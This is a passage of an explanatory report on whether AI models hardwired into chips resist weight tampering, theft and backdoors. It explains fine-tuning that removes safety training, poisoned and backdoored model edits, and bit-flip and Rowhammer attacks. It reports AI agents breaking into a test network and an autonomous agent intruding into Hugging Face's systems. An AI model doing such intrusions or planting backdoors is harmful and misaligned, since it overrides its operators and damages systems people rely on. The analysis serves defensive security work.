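# Neural networks fixed in hardware: how far they resist tampering, theft and backdoors

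## What is a hardwired neural network, and what might an attacker want from it?

A hardwired neural network is a trained AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are physically built into a chip. An ordinary computer stores a model as a file, loads it into memory and can overwrite it at any time. On a hardwired chip, the manufacturer sets the weights in the wiring or in read-only memory, and no later instruction can change them. The Toronto company Taalas announced a commercial example, the HC1, in February 2026. It carries Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta publishes for anyone to download. The chip designer AMD has since bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, according to the Russian-language news item *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

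Such a chip may be more secure because its fixed numbers can't be rewritten and a chip is harder to copy than a file. How far this protects the network depends on which numbers the chip fixes, who the attacker is and what they want.

### The numbers inside a model

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every question. The research organisation RAND describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, which explains why both thieves and saboteurs target them. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and the network computes new ones for each input.

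Language models use a layered design, the transformer. Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that the computer scientist Fang Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, uses as a worked example, has 32 layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*. In the first half of a layer, the attention step, the processor multiplies *x* by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far and takes an average of their values, in which closer matches count for more:

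$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The KV cache, a working memory that grows with the text, stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

The second half of the layer, the feed-forward step, uses three more weight matrices:

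$$W_2\left(\sigma(W_1x)\odot(W_3x)\right)$$

Here σ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. These matrices hold 60–67% of all the weights, by Li's count. After the last layer, the model scores each of 32,000 possible next tokens, software picks one, and the process repeats.

The matrices never change while the model runs, but the activations and the KV cache change with every token. A hardwired chip can therefore fix the matrices, while the activations and the cache need writable memory somewhere.

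Engineers usually shrink a model before putting it into silicon. Quantisation does this by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. Llama-2-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 at 4 bits, but each stored 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values. Taalas's HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's launch announcement, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic concedes that this lowers quality somewhat compared with the same model on a graphics processor (GPU).

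### Where the weights sit

Most computers hold a running model in DRAM, the standard main memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. DRAM is dense and cheap, but it needs its own manufacturing process, so it sits on separate chips. According to Bajic, accessing it is thousands of times slower than accessing memory on the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most AI accelerators use, consists of stacks of DRAM right beside the processor, with a much wider connection.

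SRAM, which sits on the same chip as the arithmetic, is fast but bulky. The chip company Cerebras fits 44 gigabytes of it on a processor the size of an entire silicon wafer, according to the newsletter article *Hardwired*.

Software can rewrite DRAM, HBM and SRAM in an instant, but it can't rewrite mask ROM, which has no circuit for writing. The factory sets the contents of mask ROM as a pattern of transistors or connections. Mask ROM is also compact. For one older manufacturing process, Li assumes 0.12 square micrometres per bit, compared with 0.3 for SRAM.

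The pattern is made in the same way as the rest of the chip. A foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, builds it up layer by layer on a wafer, using a patterned plate called a mask to print each layer. The transistors come first, in the silicon itself, and layers of metal wiring go on top. The designers hand over the finished design at a step called tape-out, and the foundry then makes the mask set and starts production. A mask set costs about $2–3 million even for the older process in Li's estimate, so a company that wants to sell many different models has good reason to keep the weights in as few layers as possible. Taalas changes two metal layers from one model to the next, and the chip has more than 100 layers in total, according to SiliconANGLE. Taalas told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that it can go from a new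 set of weights to working cards in two months. Even a small change to the base weights requires a re-spin, which means new masks for the changed layers and another production run.

### How a cloud service runs a model

Most people reach a language model through a cloud service, so that is what a hardwired chip has to beat on security. In outline, such a service works like this:

1. The developer stores the trained weights as a file, normally with encryption. Staff and programs with the right credentials can read the file, and anyone with permission to save a new version can write it.
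2. Each server that will run the model fetches a copy. Encryption protects the copy on the network, but every server is one more place to read the weights, and a server that does not check what it has received will accept an altered file.
3. The server decrypts the file and loads the weights into GPU memory. Software with full control of the server may be able to read or write them there.
4. For every token, the GPU fetches weights from that memory and multiplies. The copy in memory remains rewritable for as long as the service runs.
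5. The remote user gets text back. The user can neither read nor write the weights, although a large collection of answers reveals a good deal about them.

Weights are difficult to protect in steps 3 and 4. Encryption covers them in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can use them (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Cloud companies and AI developers are turning to confidential computing, which runs the model in an isolated part of the hardware, encrypts its memory and provides attestation, a cryptographic statement of what the device is running. *AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 paper, argues that this helps but isn't enough against the most capable attackers, because even the best of these systems depend on dozens of components, and compromising any one can expose the weights.

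DRAM also has a physical weakness called Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of cells can drain charge from the next row and flip bits there. Large models have to be stored in DRAM because of their size (*BARE-AI*, 2026), so their weights are exposed to this effect. An attacker who can exploit it can change the weights without write permission.

A hardwired chip removes the first three steps from daily operation, along with the rewritable copy in the fourth. But the weight file still exists. After the model is trained, someone converts the file into a chip layout, and the foundry receives the layout as mask patterns, so anyone who alters the file before tape-out alters every chip made from it.

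### Three aims and four positions

An attacker may want to tamper with a model, extract it or insert a backdoor. Tampering is an unauthorised change to the model or the system that runs it. Model extraction is the unauthorised recovery of the weights or a working equivalent. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by what they damage. An integrity violation makes a model misperform in a way that suits the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, including the weights, and NIST remarks that the rest of computer security would call this a breach of confidentiality. Tampering and backdoors are attacks on integrity, and extraction is an attack on confidentiality. (NIST also lists attacks on availability, which stop a service from working. Fixed weights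 bear on those only indirectly.)

A system can have one of these properties without the other. For example, *Tessera* (2026), a design for feeding encrypted weights to small AI accelerators, encrypts them by combining each bit with one bit of a secret stream. Someone who taps the memory cannot read the weights, but if that person flips an encrypted bit, the same bit flips in the decrypted weight and the system does not detect the change. *Tessera* lists this among its limitations as a security-critical gap. Mask ROM has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nobody can rewrite it, but a chip that multiplies directly by its wiring has to keep the weights there unencrypted, so anyone who can see the wiring can in principle read them. The fact that the weights cannot be rewritten therefore supports a claim about integrity, but a claim about theft needs a separate argument.

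Backdoors need separate treatment because an attacker can plant one while the model is still a file, and hardwiring the model then preserves the backdoor. According to NIST, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, through the training code or by changing the weights directly, and must later get the trigger into an input.

An exact copy of a large network is practically impossible to extract with existing side-channel attacks (which work from leaked signals such as power use), according to the blog Computer Architecture Today, but a thief may be content with a model that behaves much the same. Li gives three motives for theft: to redistribute a pirated copy, to study a competitor's design, and to work out better attacks on the original. Gekker and colleagues add that a thief with the weights can remove a model's safeguards with fairly little extra training. These risks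 don't matter much for the base weights of the HC1, which holds a model that anyone can download, but they would matter a great deal for a chip with an unpublished model on it.

What an attacker can do also depends on what access they have. A remote user can only send inputs and read outputs. An intruder or insider at the operator controls some of the software or accounts that run the service, perhaps including the host, the ordinary computer that sends inputs to the chip. A holder of the chip can work on it directly, with time and instruments. A supplier or foundry handles the weights or the design before the chip is made. One person can have two of these kinds of access, as a data-centre technician might.

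*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) groups hardware attackers by what they can access. Some can reach only the memory and connections outside the chip, some can attack structures on it, and others insert hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) during design or manufacture. Hardwiring leaves the first group with much less to attack, because the base weights never cross an external connection.

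Hardwiring may also give many more people physical access to the hardware. In a cloud service, only data-centre staff have that access. The blog post *AI baked into silicon* predicts hardwired models in wearables, appliances and medical devices. Every buyer would then have physical access, and the maker would have no record of use and no way to withdraw access. However, Taalas launched the HC1 as a server card behind an online service.

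The table lists the routes each attacker could try. Each route is worth examining but may not work.

| Position | Tampering | Extraction | Backdoor insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Exploit a software flaw to gain write access | Train an imitation on the model's answers | Plant poisoned text where a developer will collect training data |
| Intruder or insider at the operator | Rewrite weights in storage or memory; on a hardwired chip, change whatever stays writable | Copy the weight file; on a hardwired chip, record what passes through the host | Swap in a backdoored file or, on a hardwired chip, a backdoored adapter (a small writable set of extra weights) |
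| Holder of the chip | Disturb the memory or the computation | Measure power use or emissions; photograph the silicon | Load a backdoored adapter and pass the device on |
| Supplier or foundry | Alter the weights or the circuit before production | Read the weights from the design files or masks | Plant it in the weights before tape-out, or in the circuit as a hardware Trojan |

### Security as a secondary claim

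The people who build these chips mostly want speed and lower energy use. When a conventional processor runs Llama-2-7B for one user, it must read every weight from DRAM for each token, even though the weights never change. Li estimates that moving those 14 gigabytes takes about 2.24 joules, not counting any arithmetic. At 20 tokens a second, that is about 45 watts.

Bajic's announcement covers speed, cost and power, and makes no security claim. AMD gave inference performance and efficiency as its reasons for buying Taalas. Academic designs have similar priorities. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a read-only-memory accelerator as a way to save energy. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) reports improvements in throughput, energy use and mask costs for a design that puts the weights in metal wires.

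The clearest exception is Li's paper, which has "Secure" in its subtitle. Li argues that extracting the weights from a chip costs an attacker far more than copying a file. The claim covers only extraction, not tampering or backdoors, and rests on estimates of what equipment and expertise cost. Li did not make a chip, but evaluated the design with a software model and two small prototypes on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for testing. In its hardwired form, the larger prototype, a toy network with 16,384 weights, needed about three times the logic available on the FPGA, so it never ran. Li reports no attack on either prototype, and acknowledges that fixed weights produce repeatable power signatures that might reveal them.

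Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module" designed for security from the start. It would have a tamper-resistant enclosure, a weight store that can be written only once, a minimal interface and built-in attestation. They expect it to take several years to reach production. A hardwired chip has something like the write-once weight store, but Bajic's announcement doesn't mention any of the other features.

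One web search and one search of research preprints found no published security test of a real hardwired language-model chip, though they may have missed one. Nearly all the relevant attacks come from work on GPUs, conventional accelerators, memory and other chips, so whether each would work on a hardwired model has to be inferred.

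## How are the weights fixed, and what stays writable?

To fix a weight, a designer needs a circuit that always multiplies by the same number. The factory can write the number into mask ROM, build a multiplier that works only for that number, or run a wire from the input to a region of the chip that represents the number. The choice determines where on the chip someone would have to look to read or alter the weights. Designs also differ a good deal in what they leave in writable memory.

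### Weights in read-only memory

Mask ROM is a grid of wires. Where a row crosses a column, the factory either makes a connection or leaves it out, and the chip reads the two cases as 1 and 0. Storing the weight 5 in four bits (0101) takes four crossings, two with a connection and two without. To use the weight, the chip switches on the row, senses which columns are connected to it and passes the four bits to a multiplier beside the memory. If the input is 3, the multiplier returns 15. The same multiplier could use any other weight, so the weight is fixed only by the bits stored in the memory.

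Designers can save space and energy by merging the memory with the multiplier. *Cramming more weight data onto compute in memory macros* presents a ROM array that does the multiplying and adding itself. Each cell is a single transistor that can represent more than two values. Bajic of Taalas told The Next Platform that one transistor in the HC1 similarly stores four bits and does the multiplication that goes with them, using only digital circuits, but he kept the method secret.

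One of Taalas's patent filings, "Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding", suggests how this might work. It describes multiplier circuits that produce a set of outputs, and memory cells that store addresses associated with the weights. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so each input has only 16 possible products. If the weights run from 0 to 15 and the input is 3, a shared bank of multipliers computes 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 45, and puts each product on its own wire. The cell for a weight of 5 then only has to select the wire carrying 15. In Llama-2-7B, each input to the query matrix is multiplied by 4,096 weights, so 16 multiplications would replace 4,096.

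Choosing one of 16 wires takes four bits of information, which would fit Bajic's description. Another filing, "Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections", covers read-only memory in which the masks set the contents. But this account is a reconstruction, and Taalas has not confirmed that the HC1 works this way. It is also unclear how a four-bit transistor fits with the chip's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights.

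The transistor count at least makes the density claim plausible. According to The Next Platform, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors. It holds eight billion weights, so it has fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting all the circuitry on the chip. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so a 3-bit weight in SRAM would need 18 transistors just to store it.

### The HC1

The HC1 is the only language-model chip compared in this section that has been manufactured. The foundry TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process. At 815 square millimetres, it is close to the largest chip that current equipment can print in one piece. Its card uses about 200 watts and plugs into a server through PCI Express, the usual slot for graphics cards. A server with ten cards draws about 2,500 watts. By Taalas's own measurements, the chip generates around 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas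 runs a public chatbot on it and offers access to developers, so outsiders have used a hardwired model, though only over a network.

Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, described the chip to The Next Platform as two connected "recall fabrics". One is made of mask ROM and holds the model, and the other is made of SRAM and holds the KV cache, adapters and other fine-tuning. The HC1 has no HBM, so on a single card the KV cache has to fit on the chip.

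Taalas changes only two metal layers from one model's chip to the next. The transistors and the rest of the wiring stay the same, so those two layers must contain everything that distinguishes one model's chip from another's. Anyone who wants to read the model, or change it before production, therefore needs to read or alter only those two layers.

The public descriptions don't establish where the HC1 keeps its embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input), whether the card or the host picks the next token, or what firmware the card runs. A thread on the forum Tildes, *Chat Jimmy a nearly instantaneous AI chatbot*, quotes what appears to be another Taalas patent. The quoted text describes one set of memories that includes ROM, a second that includes RAM, and fine-tuning that makes up for performance lost to noise in dense memory. If a product kept such corrections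 in RAM, an operator could not switch off the writable part without losing normal quality. The text does not show that the HC1 does this.

Larger models need more than one chip. Kharya said the next generation would hold 20 billion weights per chip, and The Next Platform guessed that Taalas based its performance figures for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, on about 35 cards. In such a system, the base weights stay inside the chips, but activations pass from card to card over PCI Express.

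### Read-only weights with writable adapters

Several academic designs start from the same division as the HC1 and describe it more openly. They rely on the fact that an adapter does not have to overwrite anything. For an input *x*, a layer with an adapter computes

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

*W* is the base matrix, and *A* and *B* are two much smaller matrices that form the adapter. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, a common choice, they contain 131,072 numbers together, less than 1% as many. The chip can compute *Wx* from ROM and *B*(*Ax*) from SRAM, then add the results. A new adapter changes the sum without changing *W*.

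ROMA is one such design, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Huixi Intelligence and Microsoft Research Asia, according to BestHub's *Can ROM‑Based LLM Accelerators Reach 20,000 tokens/s and End the GPU Era?* It puts a quantised base model in ROM and keeps the adapter and the KV cache in SRAM. Zhang and colleagues' BitROM and a design called TOM quantise further, allowing only the weights −1, 0 and +1, so multiplying means subtracting, skipping or adding the input. BitROM splits the KV cache between DRAM on the chip and DRAM outside it. TOM builds its read-only memory from ordinary logic gates and places writable adapters next to it. The results for all three come from circuit models and simulation.

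Designers of image-recognition chips can put the boundary between fixed and writable weights almost anywhere in the network. Some research designs fix whole layers and keep others in SRAM. Others divide the channels within a layer, or mix fixed and trainable weights at the level of the small filters that scan the image. A maker could describe any of these designs as having weights in ROM, so a buyer needs to know which weights are in ROM and what share of the total they make up.

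### Multipliers built for one weight

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture has no weight memory. Li compares the idea to the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s, with one model per chip. Because every weight is set before the chip is designed, the design tools can replace each general multiplier with a circuit that multiplies by a single fixed number.

Li's example is the weight 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, or a quarter plus an eighth:

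$$0.375x = \frac{x}{4} + \frac{x}{8}$$

Halving a binary number moves its digits one place to the right, just as dividing by ten does in decimal. A circuit can do this by connecting each wire one position further along, which takes no gates. Multiplying *x* by 3/8 therefore needs only one adder, to sum *x*/4 and *x*/8. If *x* is 40, the adder receives 10 and 5 and returns 15. Li puts the count at 16 gates, against 250 for a general multiplier. Subtraction helps with other weights. For example, 7*x* is easier to build as 8*x* − *x* than as 4*x* + 2*x* + *x*.

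Li's method sets any weight smaller in magnitude than 1/64 to zero and leaves out its circuit. Li expects this to affect 15–25% of weights in a typical quantised model. The network on the chip therefore differs slightly from the one in the original file, so anyone checking the chip would have to compare it with the converted version.

There are good reasons to doubt Li's chip sizes. Li's ideal figure for a complete unit that multiplies and adds to a running total is 243 gates. The design builds every layer separately, so it cannot share these units between weights. A model with 1.1 billion weights would need up to 267 billion gates, each made of several transistors, whereas the whole HC1 has 53 billion transistors. Yet Li fits this model on 520 square millimetres of a much older process by counting each weight as four bits of compact ROM instead of as an adder circuit. Even then, Li's sum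 comes to 850 square millimetres before the paper lowers it to 520, citing "optimized synthesis".

In Li's test of a single neuron with 64 inputs, the hardwired version used a little over half as much logic as one with general multipliers. But in Li's larger test network, the hardwired version used 15 times as much logic as one that kept its weights in memory. The Chinese Academy of Sciences team that designed the HNLPU, described below, laid out a circuit for a matrix of 131,072 four-bit weights and found that constant multipliers took up 14.3 times the area of the SRAM that would hold the same weights. A chip that hardwired a large language model in Li's way would probably have to be much bigger than Li's paper suggests.

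### Dividing the work between chip and host

Li's paper is more useful for its account of which jobs a chip can hand over. The chip has no DRAM or SRAM, so it can't remember earlier tokens. The host does that. For each token, the two work as follows:

1. The host turns the text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in its own memory.
2. The chip multiplies the embedding by the first layer's query, key and value matrices and sends the results to the host.
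3. The host adds the key and value to the KV cache, computes attention and returns the answer to the chip.
4. The chip runs the feed-forward step and moves on to the next layer, where steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After the last layer, the chip sends the host a score for each of the 32,000 possible next tokens, and the host picks one.

For Llama-2-7B, Li counts 832 kilobytes transferred per token, with 16 going out and 8 coming back at every layer, plus 64 for the final scores. This count leaves out the query, which the host also needs to compute attention. Including it adds 8 kilobytes per layer and brings the total to 1,088. An ordinary USB 3.0 connection can handle either amount. The host's attention calculations are the bottleneck, and Li expects 10–20 tokens per second with a laptop processor.

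Li's list of fixed matrices also omits the fourth attention matrix that a transformer normally has, which combines the results of attention before the feed-forward step. The list contains only the query, key and value matrices and the three feed-forward ones. In Llama-2-7B, the omitted matrices contain about 537 million weights, or 8% of the model. If the host did the multiplication for these matrices, their base weights would be in ordinary rewritable memory.

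Even with every matrix in the chip, the host would handle activations at all 32 layers and choose every word of the output. An attacker who controls the host would therefore gain far more than in a design that runs entirely on the chip. Li also suggests hardwiring only the feed-forward step and keeping the query, key and value matrices in SRAM, so that owners could update part of the model. Li puts those matrices at 30–40% of the weights.

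### Weights as wire routes

The HNLPU, or Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit, encodes each weight by where a wire connects. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* describes a design for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Each number that a layer produces has its own block of circuitry, called a hardwired neuron. The block has 16 regions, one for each value a 4-bit weight can take. To multiply an input by 3, the designers run its wire to the region for 3.

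Suppose a neuron has inputs 2, 4, 1 and 3, with weights 3, 6, 3 and 6. Multiplying one at a time gives 6 + 24 + 3 + 18 = 51. The hardwired neuron first adds up the inputs that arrive in each region, 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 + 3 = 7, and then multiplies once per region: 3 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 51. In general,

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \sum_v v\left(\sum_{i:\,w_i=v} x_i\right)$$

where *v* runs over the 16 possible weight values. A real neuron in this design has 2,880 inputs. They arrive one binary digit at a time, so adding them up within a region starts with simply counting ones. After that, the neuron needs 16 small multipliers instead of 2,880.

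The weights appear only in metal layers M8 to M11, well above the transistors, and the circuitry underneath is the same whatever the weights are. The designers can't know in advance how many inputs will go to each region, so they provide spare capacity. Every neuron has 106 counting circuits with 32 inputs each, or 3,392 places for 2,880 wires, which is enough for any distribution among the regions. This method took 0.95 times the area of SRAM, compared with 14.3 times for constant multipliers in the same comparison.

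The team chose those layers to save money, because the chips can share all their other masks. As a result, the trained matrices occupy a few known layers, as they do in the HC1.

The complete system has 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each. GPT-oss divides each feed-forward step into 128 alternatives, called experts, and uses four of them for each token. Each chip holds eight of each layer's experts. The attention matrices, including the fourth one that Li's list lacks, are spread across the chips, which exchange partial results over direct links. Attention, the other non-matrix calculations and the choice of the next token take place on the chips.

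The HNLPU still relies on external memory. Every chip has its own HBM, which stores the embedding tables, and generating a token begins with a lookup in them. The KV cache is stored first in 320 megabytes of SRAM on each chip, then in HBM once the SRAM is full. The current design has no adapters, which the paper leaves to future work, together with programmable methods of choosing tokens and circuits for correcting errors.

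The evidence for the HNLPU is stronger than for Li's chip, but no HNLPU has been made yet. The team wrote the main parts in a hardware description language, laid them out for a 5-nanometre process and ran the standard checks that the layout obeys the manufacturing rules and matches the intended circuit. They also simulated its speed and power.

### What each design leaves writable

The table shows what is fixed and what is writable in each design. "Unclear" means the descriptions of the design don't settle the point.

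| Part of the system | HC1 | HNLPU | Immutable Tensor Architecture | ROMA, BitROM and TOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main weight matrices | Fixed in mask ROM; two metal layers differ between models | Fixed in metal layers M8–M11 | Fixed in logic; fourth attention matrix unclear | Fixed in ROM |
| Embeddings | Unclear | Writable, in HBM | Writable, on the host | Unclear |
| Adapters | Writable, in SRAM | None in the current design | None in the current design | Writable |
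| KV cache | Writable, in SRAM | Writable, in SRAM and HBM | Writable, on the host | Writable; partly outside the chip in BitROM |
| Choice of next token (sampling) | Unclear | Circuit on the chip | Host software | Unclear |
| Firmware and control | Unclear | Arithmetic runs without instructions; other firmware unclear | Arithmetic runs without instructions; host software is writable | Unclear |
| Evidence | Manufactured and in use | Layout and simulation | Calculations and small FPGA tests | Simulation |

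The HNLPU and Li's design fix not quite all of the base weights. The exception is the embeddings, which are trained like the other weights. The model looks them up instead of multiplying by them, so hardwiring them saves less energy. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, about 131 million in all or 2% of the model, and every word of the input passes through these embeddings.

The KV cache can grow very large. In Li's example, each token adds 16 kilobytes per layer, or 512 kilobytes over 32 layers, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs a gigabyte. Newer models use more compact caches, but long documents still give designers a reason to add external memory, and someone could tap or disturb the connection to it.

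Firmware is the hardest part to assess. Li's chip has no program counter and fetches no instructions, so its arithmetic contains no program to replace. The HNLPU's arithmetic also runs without instructions. But a usable product also has to start up, communicate over PCI Express or USB, manage power and report errors, and manufacturers commonly control these functions with updatable firmware. None of these designs comes with a public description of that firmware or of how the device would check an update.

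### The AMD purchase and later chips

AMD announced on August 6, 2026, that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. It confirmed on November 17 that the purchase had closed, according to Kosmo's German-language article *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien*. Up to $1.4 billion of the $2.9 billion price depends on conditions that AMD has not published.

AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reports that the hardwired chips will complement the GPUs, not replace them, and that AMD has not said which accelerators will use the technology or when. How the two kinds of chip share the work will matter for security. For example, a KV cache held on a GPU, or any part of the model run there, would be in rewritable memory.

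In February, Taalas told The Next Platform that it would have a 20-billion-weight model on a chip by the summer. It intended to run a much larger model across several cards by the end of the year, using a second generation called HC2. The reports of the closing of AMD's acquisition don't mention either model. Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026), published on November 23, describes only the Llama 3.1 8B chip and calls it the company's first demonstrator.

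## Which attacks on a model's weights does fixing them stop?

If a model's weights are fixed in hardware, an intruder has no weight file to replace and no copy in memory to overwrite. The value of this protection depends on what attackers can do with altered weights and whether a cheaper defence would also stop them.

### Replacing or retraining the weight file

The crudest attack is to save a different model under the same name. The server loads it at the next restart. A subtler attacker fine-tunes the original, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Each training step measures how far the model's output is from the desired one (the loss, *L*) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

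$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the step size. At the end, the attacker saves the new weights over the old ones. Like the crude swap, this works only if the attacker can write to the place the server loads the weights from.

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The model then complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused. Fine-tuning can also change behavior far beyond what the examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the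 time to selected questions unrelated to code.

Anyone can alter the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in the same way on a rented GPU, but no one can write the altered weights into an HC1 that has already been made. The attacker would have to order a new chip or fit the change into an adapter.

### Editing a few weights

Fine-tuning usually moves most of the weights a little. An attacker with a narrower aim can leave nearly all of them alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed single facts in a language model by altering one feed-forward matrix in one layer:

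$$W' = W + uv^{T}$$

For an input *x*, the edited matrix gives *Wx* + *u*(*v*·*x*). If *v* is chosen so that *v*·*x* is close to zero for most inputs, the edit does almost nothing until the chosen subject comes up. Then it adds the vector *u*, and the model produces the new "fact".

As a demonstration in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard benchmark.

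A change that is activated by a trigger can be just as hard to notice. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes a face-recognition network that other researchers had retrained to respond to a hidden trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 2.35% on average.

Both kinds of change end with somebody overwriting numbers in a matrix, which a hardwired chip doesn't allow. (The term *uv*<sup>T</sup> has the same form as a very small adapter, however, which matters for chips that accept one.)

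### Who can get write access?

An outsider normally has to break into a network before overwriting a weight file, and AI agents have made break-ins easier. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, and AISI planted no deliberate way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The AI models being tested started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

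OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and one standard Windows protection for login secrets was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to reach. Real attackers would also have to get past the model provider's monitoring.

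Yet something similar had already happened outside a test. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The company's log of the attack had more than 17,000 events. OpenAI later revealed that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

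Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public model, and the AISI test didn't involve weights. But someone with administrator rights on the machines that store or run a model can usually overwrite it, and a few hundred dollars is a low price for those rights. An intruder with the same rights on a server full of HC1 cards could read users' questions, change the host software and perhaps load an adapter, but couldn't alter the base weights.

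### How one flipped bit changes a weight

An attacker without write access may still be able to flip bits in DRAM with Rowhammer. The harm depends on which bits flip.

An 8-bit weight usually stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the processor later multiplies by a scale factor. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on:

$$w = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + 16\,b_4 + 8\,b_3 + 4\,b_2 + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

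The weight +5 is 00000101. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. If the lowest bit flips, it becomes 4, and the network will probably behave as before.

A bit flip can change a floating-point weight much more. The common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. It adds 15 to the exponent so that the stored number is never negative. The weight 0.5 is 2<sup>−1</sup>, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format that many language models use, the exponent has eight bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

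An attacker can make a single floating-point weight large enough to overwhelm the rest of its layer, so networks with floating-point weights are easy to disrupt, and researchers took longer to work out how to attack quantised ones.

### Finding the bits that matter

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, worked out how to do it. They wanted the smallest set of flips that would do the most damage. If *B* is the original set of weight bits, *B̂* the altered set, *x* a batch of inputs and *t* the outputs of the undamaged network, the problem is

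$$\max_{\hat B}\;\; L\big(f(x;\hat B),t\big) - L\big(f(x;B),t\big)$$

with a limit on how many bits may differ. There are far too many combinations to try them all. Their method, progressive bit search, uses the gradient (the same quantity that guides training) to estimate which bit in each layer would hurt most. It tries each candidate in turn, undoes it, and keeps only the one that raised the loss most. Then it starts again with the damaged network.

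Flipping 13 chosen bits out of the 93 million in the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 labels. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The danger therefore comes almost entirely from an attacker who knows the weights well enough to choose which bits to flip.

Storing weights in fewer bits gave little protection. Over five trials on a smaller network, ResNet-20, the attack needed 7 to 17 bit flips with 8-bit weights and 7 to 12 with 4-bit weights. The low precision of a chip like the HC1 wouldn't be much of a defence if its weights were in ordinary memory.

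Rakin and colleagues contributed a way to search for the bits to flip. They flipped the chosen bits in software and left it to others to show that an attacker could do so in a real machine.

### Flipping bits in real memory

Rowhammer, the usual way to flip bits in a running machine, works by reading rows of DRAM repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring rows. DRAM rewrites every row many times a second to make up for normal leakage, so the attacker has to fit all the reads between two refreshes. Modern DRAM also detects rows that are read unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers hide the real target among decoys.

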